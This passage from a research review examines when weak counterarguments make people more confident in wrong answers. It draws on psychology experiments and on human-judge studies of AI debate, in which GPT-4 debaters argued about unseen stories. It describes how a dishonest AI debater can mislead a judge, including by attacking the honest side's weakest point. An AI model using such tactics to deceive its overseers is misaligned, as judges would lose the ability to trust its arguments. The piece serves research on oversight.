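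They also asked how much of the effect came from the feeling of ease. In studies that measured that feeling, it accounted for about half of the effect at most. The rest must have another cause. For instance, people who search for many examples may also think of more counterexamples.

In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, disputes even the corrected figure. The correction gave tiny samples as much weight as large ones, and seven results with fewer than ten people each strongly influenced it. Weighting the same results by sample size lowers the estimated correlation to .006. The blog also analyzed 128 published tests and found that 83% were statistically significant, but the strength of the evidence suggested that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published every result.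 The weighted estimate depends heavily on a few very large samples, as the blog acknowledges, but those are the samples least likely to produce a false result by chance.

Two large replications of the 1991 assertiveness experiment support the sceptical view. Yeager and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, ran it with about 1,300 American adults from a representative sample. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) ran it with 661 people. Neither found a significant effect. Groncki and colleagues also ran three eyewitness studies, each with more than 300 people, in which they varied how many reasons or memories the witnesses had to produce. The number did not affect the witnesses' confidence in their identifications.

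In three of these four studies by Groncki and colleagues, people found the longer task harder but apparently didn't use that difficulty when making their judgments. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found something similar in two preregistered experiments with 392 people. The manipulation changed how easy the task felt but had no direct effect on judgments. These results cast some doubt on the explanation of the war experiment, which depends on people noticing the difficulty and then drawing a conclusion from it.

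There are also specific doubts about Sanna's work. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn reported "odd statistical patterns" in his data, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). Replication Index counts eight retracted papers. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists three of them, including one on subjective ease in judgments of the past, but not the war experiments. RYOrtho, an orthopaedics news site, reported that the universities did not explain their findings and that Simonsohn had no evidence that any co-author had manipulated data. None of this proves that the war results are wrong, but it would be unwise to rely on them until someone else reproduces them with a much larger sample.

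The basketball and belief perseverance experiments do not depend on Sanna's data, so some evidence of backfire would remain even if the war results did not hold up. The large replications tested assertiveness and eyewitness memory, not beliefs about whether an event could have gone differently. Replication Index suggests that assertiveness may be especially hard to shift because people have settled opinions about themselves, and that how easily thoughts come to mind could matter more where people have little information to draw on. Few American students have settled opinions about a nineteenth-century war in Nepal, and a judge deciding a question about a text she can't see also has little to draw on.

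### When someone else finds the reasons

Suppose an honest debater lists ten ways the Gurkhas could have won. The judge gets all ten reasons without having to think of them. On the fluency account, the longer list should persuade her more, if the later reasons are any good. Weingarten and Hutchinson excluded conditions in which people only read what others had written, because readers don't experience the difficulty of producing examples. So even their more favourable estimate is not evidence about judges, who only read the debater's list.

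Some experiments have tested how ready-made explanations affect people's judgments. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1995 experiment by Wong in which people read either the real results of studies of teaching methods or the opposite results. In general, people found a result more obvious when it came with an explanation. The paper also describes experiments by Maguire and others on surprising events, such as someone oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. People who were given a plausible explanation, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm, were less surprised than people who had to think of one themselves.

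These findings suggest that a ready-made explanation can persuade people at least as much as one they come up with themselves. In a debate, this can help either side, because the dishonest debater supplies explanations too. The findings are also in slight tension with Koehler's finding that people who come up with their own hypotheses are less overconfident. But Koehler's participants were choosing among possibilities, while Maguire's were explaining something they knew had happened, so both findings could be right.

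Reading a confident case for one answer might also make the alternatives harder to think of. Munnich and colleagues tested this with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, who read about four research studies. Some participants didn't learn the results, some learned them and had to explain them, and some received the results with an explanation. Everyone then explained how each study could have come out differently and rated how hard that was. Receiving a result and an explanation did not reliably make the task harder. The online workers' ratings differed significantly between groups for two of the four studies, but those who hadn't seen the results found the task hardest.

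The experiment also found little sign of hindsight bias. Munnich and colleagues think this may be because everyone had to explain an alternative before judging the result. They couldn't check this because no group skipped that step. If they are right, explaining one alternative for each study was enough to remove the bias, and nobody had to produce ten.

A debater's difficulty in finding arguments could still affect the judge if it shows. A debater who has trouble arguing for an assigned answer may hedge, repeat herself or change the subject, and the judge may conclude that there are few good arguments for it. The judge would then be reacting to someone else's difficulty, which none of these experiments studied. The effect would probably be weaker in writing than in speech, because a written reason that took an hour to find can look just like one that took a minute.

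Padding might make the debater's struggle easier to see. A debater with turns left to fill may start with the reinforcements and end with the assassinations, and the judge may notice the reasons getting worse. But padding may also help the debater, since it was one of the manipulations that together swayed verdicts in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates.

The war experiments apply most directly when the judge has to think of objections herself. Someone running a debate might ask her to list reasons the answer she favours could be wrong, hoping to make her more careful. If the fluency account is right, asking for one or two reasons would be safer than asking for ten.

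A consultancy judge is in a similar position even if nobody gives her such an instruction. She has no opposing debater, so she has to think of any objections to the consultant's answer herself. If she tries and can't, she may become more confident in a wrong answer than the consultant's arguments alone would have made her. An honest debater who supplied even a mediocre objection would save her some of that search. So if difficulty thinking of objections raises judges' confidence, it may do so more in consultancy than in debate.

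The effect may be small in either case when the judge can't see the text under discussion. If no objections come to mind, she can easily blame that on not having read it. In the 2003 experiments, blaming the difficulty on a lack of knowledge was enough to remove the backfire.

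## When an advocate's case is weak: mock legal disputes and the stick contest

A debate judge gets reasons from the debaters instead of searching for them, but she can still draw conclusions from how good those reasons are. If someone who badly wants to win makes a weak case, the judge may decide that there was nothing better to say and become less confident in that person's answer. Psychologists have found this kind of backfire in mock legal disputes and in a game about hidden sticks. These experiments are closer to debate than the earlier ones because most of them involve evidence from someone who is openly trying to persuade. The conclusion people draw is often sensible, and it misleads them mainly when they expect too much of the advocate.

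### A weak defence after a strong prosecution

In *When negative evidence increases confidence*, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments on how people's confidence changes when they hear one side of a dispute and then the other. Some disputes were legal and others were informal. The second side's case was sometimes weak, meaning that people who judged it separately thought it only slightly supported that side. Hearing a weak second case often made participants more confident in the first side, and was more likely to do so when the first side's case was strong.

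Suppose a juror has heard a strong prosecution and is fairly sure the defendant is guilty. The defence then calls a single witness, who says the defendant has always been a good neighbour. On its own, this testimony would make him seem slightly more likely to be innocent, but after the prosecution's case it may make him seem guiltier. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect, in which weak evidence that would support a claim on its own lowers people's belief in it.

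McKenzie and colleagues measured how people's opinions changed between hearing the first case and hearing both, which is the right comparison for backfire. This doesn't show whether people moved away from the truth, since the first side in a dispute may deserve to win. But in a debate where the first side is wrong, growing more confident in it after hearing the second side would be backfire.

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors put the probability of guilt at 0.72 after a strong prosecution followed by a weak defence, and at 0.75 when the weak defence came first. The order of the cases therefore made little difference. To tell whether the weak defence backfired, we would need to compare these figures with the jurors' estimate after the prosecution's case alone.

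Asking people what they think halfway through the evidence can also affect their final answer. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of real legal cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and lay people. In every group, people who had rated the first piece of evidence reacted more strongly to an opposing second piece than people who had only read the first. Measuring the same judge's confidence before and after a counterargument may therefore change its effect. Comparing separate groups, one of which never sees the counterargument, avoids this problem.

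Hearing a second side usually makes people less confident, as it should. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky showed some people the arguments for one side of a legal dispute and showed others, whom they called jurors, the arguments for both. Everyone predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Those who saw only one side were more confident but generally less accurate, even though it was obvious that they were missing half the arguments. So the weak evidence effect is a reason to worry about second cases only when they are weak.

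### Falling short of a standard

McKenzie and colleagues explain their results with a reference-point model. People compare the strength of a case with a standard that they expect it to meet, and a case that falls short counts against its own side. In a simple form,

new belief = old belief + η(s − R),

where s is the strength of the case, R is the standard (the reference point) and η is how strongly people react to the difference.

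Suppose that after the prosecution's case, a juror's belief that the defendant is innocent is 0.40. The defence's case has a strength of 0.1, and η is 0.5. If the juror's standard is zero, any supporting evidence helps, and her belief rises to 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If her standard is 0.3, the same case falls short by 0.2, and her belief drops to 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. The table adds two more examples.

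| Strength of the defence (s) | Standard (R) | New belief in innocence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | Helps a little |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | Makes no difference |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Backfires |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 | Helps a lot |

The model adapts an older one by Hogarth and Einhorn. In that model, an argument moves people more when it is further from what they already believe (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025, *Dwelling on the bad*). The example leaves out this effect by keeping η fixed.

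If the standard R can be chosen freely, the model could fit almost any result, so it explains little unless something else determines R. McKenzie and colleagues present evidence on this. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) summarize their claims in *Damned by Faint Praise*: the standard is above zero, rises when the opposing case is strong, and is high because people expect each side to choose the evidence that suits it. A juror who hears a poor case from someone with every reason to make a good one may think "if that's the best they can do", and move toward the other side.

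The best support for this explanation is McKenzie and colleagues' finding that a weak case moved confidence in the intended direction when people knew its evidence had not been chosen to favor one side. The same modest evidence could therefore help or hurt its side, depending on why people thought they were hearing it.

This hurts an honest debater with a weak argument. The judge knows both debaters are trying to win, so she has reason to set a high standard for their arguments. A persuasive case for the wrong answer should raise that standard further, so the honest debater's weak argument is most likely to backfire when the judge has just heard such a case.

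### Weak evidence without an advocate

The effect also appears when nobody is obviously arguing for a side. *When good evidence goes bad* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2011) reports five such experiments. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes one in which the researchers asked 98 Americans about the midterm elections a month away. Some participants first read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race in the state.

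According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013), people who read about the endorsement put the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives at 56.3 out of 100 on average, while people who didn't read about it put it at 64.8. A separate group agreed that the endorsement was evidence for a Republican win. Republicans did take the House, so the endorsement pointed to the correct outcome but still lowered people's estimates of it.

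The effect persisted with money at stake. In two of the experiments, people could choose between a guaranteed $10 and $30 if a prediction came true. One prediction was that milk in a fridge would spoil by a certain date, and the weak evidence was a half-hour power cut. People who had seen weak evidence for a prediction were less willing to bet on it, according to Brown University's announcement of the research.

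Fernbach and colleagues think people focus on the cause they have just read about and neglect the others. Someone asked about the election with no other information might think of the economy or the president's unpopularity, but someone who has just read about the newspaper endorsement thinks about that instead, and sees that one endorsement in Colorado is unlikely to decide who controls the House. On this account, weak evidence makes an outcome seem less likely by displacing better reasons that people would have thought of themselves.

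Fernbach and colleagues say that their second experiment ruled out an obvious alternative explanation, that people took the weak evidence as a sign that there was nothing stronger. Readers of *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, were not convinced that the participants had made a mistake. One argued that people usually offer their best evidence for a claim, so weak evidence suggests that stronger evidence doesn't exist.

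Both explanations could be right in different situations, but they make different predictions about debate. If weak arguments displace better reasons, they should do most harm when the judge knows the subject and could have thought of good reasons herself. They should do less harm when she is asked about a story she has never read, because she has few reasons of her own to neglect. If the judge instead takes a weak argument as a sign that no better one exists, the harm should depend on how able and motivated she thinks the debater is.

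The displacement account also suggests a tactic. Sloman said that emphasizing an opposing position's weakest argument might be one way to undermine it. A debater for the wrong answer could do this by replying at length to the honest debater's weakest point and ignoring the rest, so that the judge focuses on that point.

### The stick contest

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, tested whether the tendency of weak evidence to backfire depends on what people expect of the person presenting it. They invented a game in which the strength of each piece of evidence is easy to measure.

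Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge can't see them and has to decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. One contestant earns money if the judge says "longer", and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each contestant chooses one of the five sticks to show the judge, who knows which answer each of them wants.

Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If she picked it at random, it is mild evidence for her claim. With lengths spread evenly between 1 and 9 inches, the probability that the average is above 5 inches rises from 50% to about 58%. But if she always shows her longest stick, the other four must be shorter than 6 inches. The probability then falls to about 4%, so the same stick should lead the judge to favor "shorter."

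The experiment had 723 participants, excluding those who failed attention checks. They first imagined being the contestants, with sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which stick each contestant would show first. About two-thirds (485) expected both to choose their strongest evidence, which was the 9-inch stick for "longer" and the 2-inch stick for "shorter". The other 238 expected something less extreme. Participants then judged a new contest, in which they saw one stick and rated their belief from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

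The weakest evidence was a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", or a 4-inch stick from the one arguing for "shorter". Taken at face value, it should have slightly raised belief in the contestant's claim. Among people who expected the strongest evidence first, it backfired, lowering belief to 34.7 (95% confidence interval 32.3 to 37.3). Among the rest, belief stayed at 50.1.

Participants' explanations suggest that many reasoned as the researchers expected. One judge wrote that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". By contrast, someone in the group that expected weaker evidence said a contestant might "show some variation to gain trust". Someone who expects this has no strong reason to think a 6-inch stick is the longest.

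An earlier run of the experiment, with 708 participants, gave similar results. In that version, the contestant arguing for "longer" always went first. A 6-inch stick lowered belief to 37.5 among people who expected the strongest evidence, and again did not backfire among the others. Because the effect appeared in two large samples, it is better established than the backfire in the war experiments. However, the same researchers ran both versions, using almost the same task.

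The first stick isn't quite a counterargument, because nobody has argued for the other side yet. Barnett and colleagues then showed everyone a stick from the opposing contestant, which is more like a debate. In most cases people moved toward the second contestant's claim. But those who had first seen a 7-inch stick became slightly more confident that the average was above 5 inches after the other contestant showed them a 4-inch stick. This would count as backfire in a debate, but the result is only suggestive because Barnett and colleagues treat their analysis of the second stick as preliminary.

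### How to model a suspicious listener

Barnett and colleagues explain these results with a model of two people, a speaker who chooses evidence and a listener who thinks about how the speaker chose it. The speaker in their general model wants to be accurate and also to persuade. In the stick contest every stick is real, so accuracy doesn't favour one stick over another, and only persuasion matters. The probability that the speaker shows a particular stick is then

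P(stick | set) ∝ L₀(claim | stick)^β.

Here L₀ is how strongly a literal listener, who takes evidence at face value, would believe the speaker's claim after seeing the stick. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how much the speaker cares about persuading. When β is 0, the speaker is equally likely to show any of the five sticks. As β grows, she chooses the most persuasive one more often.

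Suppose one stick would make a literal listener 80% confident in the claim and another 40% confident. With β at 2.26, the value that best fits the experiment, the speaker shows the first stick nearly five times as often as the second, since (0.8/0.4)^2.26 is about 4.8.

The listener works backward from the stick to the set it came from:

P(set | stick) ∝ P(stick | set) × P(set).

In other words, the listener asks how likely each possible set of five sticks was to begin with, and how likely the speaker would have been to show this stick if she had that set. A speaker with an 8-inch and a 9-inch stick would probably not show a 6-inch one, so seeing the 6-inch stick makes sets with long sticks less likely. If the listener thinks the speaker is keen enough to persuade, this outweighs the stick's own length.

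Weak evidence for a claim can lower a listener's belief in it through ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The listener learns both what the evidence is and that the speaker chose it over whatever else she had.

People can draw this inference even when no one is trying to persuade them. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows mathematically that weak evidence can lower a perfectly rational observer's belief in the claim it supports, when the only bias is in which results scientists report. If a question interests many researchers, some have probably tried strong experiments as well as weak ones. When only a weak result appears, the observer may reasonably suspect that the strong experiments failed.

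### How good is the evidence for this model?

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with McKenzie and colleagues' reference-point model using WAIC, a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. Lower scores are better.

| Model | WAIC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard of zero, so supporting evidence always helps | 57.7 | 9.9 |
| Reference-point model | −13.3 | 9.6 |
| Suspicious listener, the same for everyone | −13.3 | 9.5 |
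| Suspicious listener, depending on each person's expectations | −16.4 | 9.1 |

The model with a fixed standard of zero does far worse than the others, which is strong evidence that backfire needs explaining. The evidence for choosing between the two explanations is much weaker. The best version of the suspicious-listener model beats the reference-point model by only 3.1 points, and each score has a standard error of more than 9. The uncertainty about the difference may be smaller, because both models use the same data, but 3.1 points is still a small lead.

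The suspicious-listener model beats the reference-point model only when it uses participants' expectations. When it treats everyone alike, the two tie. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the reference-point model could use expectations too, for example by setting a higher standard for people who expect the strongest evidence. The two models may therefore describe much the same thing, with the reference-point model describing how far a case falls short and the suspicious-listener model explaining why people expected more.

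A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured people's expectations and didn't manipulate them. People who expected the strongest evidence may also have been more attentive, for instance, or better at thinking about probabilities. Barnett and colleagues compared how consistent people's answers were and found almost no difference between the groups. Restricting the analysis to people who passed the strictest checks gave nearly the same result. These results make inattention an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

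Everyone also played the contestant before playing the judge. Choosing sticks may have prompted people to think about strategy when they later judged a contestant. A debate judge who has never argued a side might think less about strategy. To settle the matter, researchers could randomly assign people to see contestants who usually show their strongest stick first or contestants who usually don't, and then show everyone the same weak stick.

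A real argument is also harder to rank than a stick. Everyone in the game knew that lengths ran from 1 to 9 inches, so they could see that 6 was weak. A judge reading about an unfamiliar subject may not know what a strong argument would look like, which could weaken the effect or make it less predictable. Barnett and colleagues also expect people to think more about the speaker's motives in some settings, such as when an expert describes forensic evidence in words instead of numbers.

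### Faint praise

Harris and colleagues tested a similar idea by changing who presented the evidence, which addresses part of the problem with the stick contest. They gave 95 students a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at university. The students saw his school grades, rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, and then read a reference.

Some students read a reference from the teacher who had taught James advanced mathematics, which said only that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. Their ratings fell significantly. Other students read the same words from a tutor who met James once a term, and their ratings did not reliably change. A third group first read the teacher's strong praise for James's mathematical ability, and adding that he was punctual and smartly dressed raised their ratings.

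The teacher's reference hurts because of what it leaves out. A mathematics teacher would know whether James was good at mathematics and would presumably want to mention it, so his silence suggests that James isn't. The tutor may simply not know. Harris and colleagues express this with Bayes' theorem:

P(h | n) = P(h) × P(n | h) / P(n).

Here h is the hypothesis that James is a good mathematician, and n means that the reference does not mention his ability. The silence lowers belief in h whenever P(n | h) is less than P(n | ¬h), that is, when the referee would be less likely to stay silent about a good mathematician than about a poor one. If the referee doesn't know how good James is, the two probabilities are about equal and the silence barely changes belief in h.

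The experiment supports this account, but less strongly than it may seem. Ratings fell more after the teacher's reference than after the tutor's, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. Harris and colleagues also asked students how likely the referee would be to stay silent in each case. Of the 62 students who had read only weak praise and answered this question, 58 gave probabilities that predict a fall, including most of those who had read the tutor's reference, whose ratings did not reliably fall. Those students may have expected the tutor's silence to have only a very small effect, but knowing only which probability a student thought was larger did not separate the two groups well.

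The third group's results suggest that a weak argument does little harm next to a strong one. Once the teacher has praised James's mathematics, no suspicious omission remains, and his punctuality counts slightly in his favour. An honest debater could therefore safely add a minor point after making her best one, but if she makes only the minor point, the judge may wonder why she didn't make a better one.

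### When the judge expects too much

This reasoning can be correct and still mislead a judge who is wrong about the debater. The following invented numbers show how much that mistake can matter.

Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that either answer is right. One debater then gives a weak argument for her answer. The judge believes this debater is able, and that she argues weakly 20% of the time when her answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the debater is right falls from 50% to

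0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%.

In fact, the debater is poor. She argues weakly 70% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. The correct figure is then

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8) = 47%.

If there were 100 debates like this and the debater were right in half of them, she would argue weakly in 35 of the 50 where she is right and 40 of the 50 where she is wrong. A weak argument from her is therefore hardly evidence that she is wrong. After hearing one, the judge becomes 80% confident in the opposing answer but should be only 53% confident.

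The mistake also strengthens an existing lean toward the wrong answer. If the case for the wrong answer had already made the judge 70% confident in it, the weak counterargument would raise her confidence to about 90%. If she had accurate beliefs about the debater, her confidence would rise only to about 73%.

Even this smaller rise is backfire, but a judge with accurate beliefs about the debater is still well calibrated on average. A judge who overrates the debater is overconfident on average, so a calibration test should detect her mistake.

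A judge could easily make this mistake with an AI debater, because a model that writes clearly and sounds well informed may seem capable even when it is bad at finding the decisive evidence. Human debaters also missed such evidence in many of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study. A judge who takes that failure as a sign that the evidence doesn't exist will move further toward the wrong answer.

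The judge may also be wrong that the argument is weak, since a good argument can look weak to someone who doesn't know enough to follow it. If she thinks the debater is skilled, she will then count the apparent weakness against a well-supported answer. Language models acting as judges may not draw the same conclusions as people.

### Resisting a strong argument

One well-known finding seems to point the other way. Tormala and Petty (2002), in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, found that people who resisted an attempt to change their minds became more certain of their original view if they believed the arguments they had resisted were strong, but not if they believed the arguments were weak.

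This makes sense as a judgment about how well a view has stood up to testing. Someone who resists a strong attack learns that her view can survive one, but she learns very little from dismissing a weak attack, because a better one might still succeed. If debate judges reason this way, a weak counterargument should leave their confidence roughly unchanged, and the counterarguments most likely to make them surer are impressive ones that fail to persuade them.

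The two findings are easier to reconcile if they differ because of what people believed about the arguments they hadn't heard. Someone who rejects a poor argument has reason to become more certain if she thinks it was the best one available, but not if she thinks better ones exist. In the stick contest, the people whose beliefs moved the wrong way were those who expected each contestant to show the strongest stick, and so had reason to think they had seen the best evidence available.

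Another difference is that Tormala and Petty measured attitude certainty, which is how sure people are of their own opinion. This certainty can change while the opinion stays the same. McKenzie and colleagues and Barnett and colleagues asked about the facts of a dispute or a set of sticks, where confidence is a judgment about which side is right. A judge in an AI debate usually gives this second kind of confidence. She also knows the debater was trying to win, so she has more reason than someone who comes across a poor argument by chance to think she has heard the best one available.

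## Human judges reading debates about a text they cannot see

Between 2022 and 2024, four papers tested debate with human judges on questions about short stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had seen little or none of it and had to decide which of two answers was right. These experiments give good evidence that weak arguments from the honest debater make judges less accurate. None shows that a weak argument is worse than no argument, although one comparison and a few transcripts suggest it is.

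All four papers took their questions from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and mostly used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges rarely have an opinion about a story they haven't read. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, judges began with between 45% and 55% confidence in an answer. Later studies, including one by Carro and colleagues, have looked at judges who start with an opinion.

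### Two early experiments where arguments didn't help

In the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers argued for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose an answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

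Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading.

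Workers who saw the arguments were 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each extra quotation supporting it, which is slight evidence against backfire. If extra quotations often hurt the answer they supported, this figure should be lower. But the analysis didn't separate weak quotations from strong ones, and writers may have found more quotations for answers that were easier to defend.

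Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Their 16 judges, the better half of a group of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges answered on a seven-point scale from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other, and could abstain by choosing the midpoint.

When the reward for abstaining was low, judges chose the wrong answer 20.7% of the time with the arguments and counterarguments, and 17.5% of the time without them. They were also confidently wrong more often with them. When the reward for abstaining was higher, the two error rates were nearly equal (13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without). None of these differences was statistically significant.

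Even a significant result would not have shown backfire, because the baseline had no arguments from either side. The honest arguments were also not especially weak. When the researchers rated a sample out of 10, honest arguments averaged 7.5 and honest counterarguments 7.9, slightly better than the dishonest ones.

### Debaters from a university debate team

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability after each round and decided when to stop. Debaters could quote the story, but the judge had seen only 3.5% of it by the end of an average human debate. The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4, then a leading language model, replaced the human debaters and consultants.

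| Procedure | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Wrong answer accepted when someone argued for it | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 16% | 11 points |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 40% | 17 points |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 22% | 16 points |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 13% | 17 points |

The fourth column comes closest to the comparison needed to test for backfire. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. When an honest debater opposed them, wrong answers won 16% of the time. A counterargument from a skilled person therefore helps a great deal on average, although some weak counterarguments could still have done harm.

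With GPT-4, the difference went the other way. Judges accepted the wrong answer in 13% of the consultancies that argued for it, but in 22% of debates. This nine-point difference could easily be chance, because only about 38 of the AI consultancies argued for wrong answers and the standard error is about seven points. If the difference is real, it is an example of backfire, since adding an honest GPT-4 debater made judges more likely to choose the wrong answer.

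Another, simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was a bad liar. A judge who could question it one-on-one for several rounds often caught it lying or got it to make a good case for the other answer. In a debate, the judge had to divide her attention between two poor debaters.

Still, the judges' habits suggest one way that weak honest arguments could have hurt accuracy. In feedback sessions, participants agreed that very few quotations in an AI's argument were a sign of dishonesty. But GPT-4 generally quoted little. Two GPT-4 debaters together produced 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 for two humans. A judge who relied on this sign would sometimes have mistaken an honest but clumsy debater for a liar. Judges did reject the right answer in 26% of the consultancies where the AI argued for it.

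### How confident were the mistaken judges?

The researchers scored judges with a rule that punishes confident mistakes:

S = log₂ p − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Before the penalty for continuing, a judge who is 60% confident in the wrong answer scores about −1.3, and one who is 99% confident in it scores about −6.6.

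The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, yet they would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. The penalty for continuing explains only about 0.2 of the 1.24 they lost. Much of the rest must come from judges who were confident and wrong.

Debate reduced this problem but didn't remove it. When judges in human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. These figures don't show how many of their errors followed a weak honest argument, or how confident the same judges would have been without it.

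### What went wrong in the lost debates

Michael and colleagues read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, often with several labels for one debate. Their percentages imply about 24 such debates. The honest debater missed important evidence in 11 of them and didn't answer the opponent's points in five. The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side in nine and stopped after a single round in six.

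To tell whether the poor arguments were worse than no argument, we would also need to know how often honest debaters missed important evidence and won anyway, but the researchers didn't label the debates that judges got right. If honest debaters missed important evidence in 55 of the 154 debates, judges got 11 of those 55 wrong, or 20%. That is half the 40% rate at which judges believed a dishonest consultant with no opponent, so the flawed arguments would still have been much better than none. But if honest debaters missed important evidence in only 22 debates, judges got half of those wrong, which is worse than in consultancy. Even then, the cause might be that those questions were harder.

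### Watching judges change their minds

The published transcripts include the judge's probabilities after each round, so they show when confidence rose and often why. The clearest example is a question about why a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War* sells weapons to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans.

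In the consultancy, a human argued for the wrong answer. After four rounds the judge was still at 50% and asked for the best evidence on the other side. The consultant mentioned that two Cubans had been arrested with weapons, but called the case for the right answer a "tough sell". The judge then moved to 70% for the wrong answer. Hearing a weak case for the right answer, from someone who wanted it to fail, had apparently made the wrong answer more convincing. The judge went back to 50% a round later and finished at 60% for the wrong answer.

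In the debate on the same question, the judge was 70% confident in the wrong answer after the opening statements, while the consultancy judge had stayed at 50% after a similar opening for that answer. The debate judge explained that the honest debater's evidence hadn't mentioned weapons, which seemed "a little sketchy". It had, and the judge later apologized. After two more rounds, the judge was 99% confident in the right answer.

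This resembles the inference people made in the stick contest, where a motivated advocate's weak case counted against the advocate. But the two sessions had different judges, and one may simply have been quicker to commit to an answer. The example also shows that the result depends heavily on when the judge stops. In a debate about another story, *The Avenger*, the judge stopped after one round, 70% confident in the wrong answer, and complained of "a real lack of strength" in the honest debater's argument.

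False statements by the honest debater seem to hurt its case more than weak arguments do. In a debate about *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater misread the story, placed some stolen emeralds on the wrong planet and admitted the mistake. The judge went from 50% to 90% confidence in the wrong answer and was comfortable deciding on this "lie" alone. In another debate, the honest debater deliberately lied about who had killed a character. The judge went from 67% to 99% confidence in the wrong answer in the final round, after the opponent had challenged the lie.

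The same reasoning helps judges when the weak debater is defending the wrong answer. In a debate about a scientist who secretly breeds flying animals, the judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 75% to 99% because even the opposing debater's arguments seemed to support it.

None of these transcripts isolates the effect of a weak counterargument. In the debates, both sides spoke between the judge's probability estimates, so a judge may have moved toward the wrong answer because the debater defending it had just made a good point. Michael and colleagues also chose several of the transcripts because they were interesting, though they picked the ones about the emeralds and the flying animals at random.

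### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and consultants in a larger experiment. Their 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Software checked every quotation against the story, so judges knew which ones were real.

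Judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% of the time in consultancies. People who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time. The 78% is an average of consultancies for right and wrong answers, and judges did worse when the consultant was wrong, so they must have accepted the wrong answer in more than 22% of the consultancies that argued for it. That share could be at most 44%, which would mean judges were always right when the consultant was honest. In debates they accepted the wrong answer only 12% of the time, so the honest debater clearly helped on average.

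Judges were slightly more confident in debates than in consultancies, but their confidence was also more accurate. If anything, they were underconfident in debates. In debates that they only read, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. This is some evidence that debate didn't often leave judges confidently wrong. But these averages combine good and bad honest arguments. Judges also couldn't report more than 95% confidence, so the near-certain mistakes in Michael and colleagues' transcripts couldn't have appeared here.

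When debates did go wrong, the usual cause was again a weak honest case. In 67% of the lost debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Often it left out a passage from the story that proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Sometimes it repeated old quotations instead of offering new ones. This matters because 81% of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire said they mostly relied on quotations.

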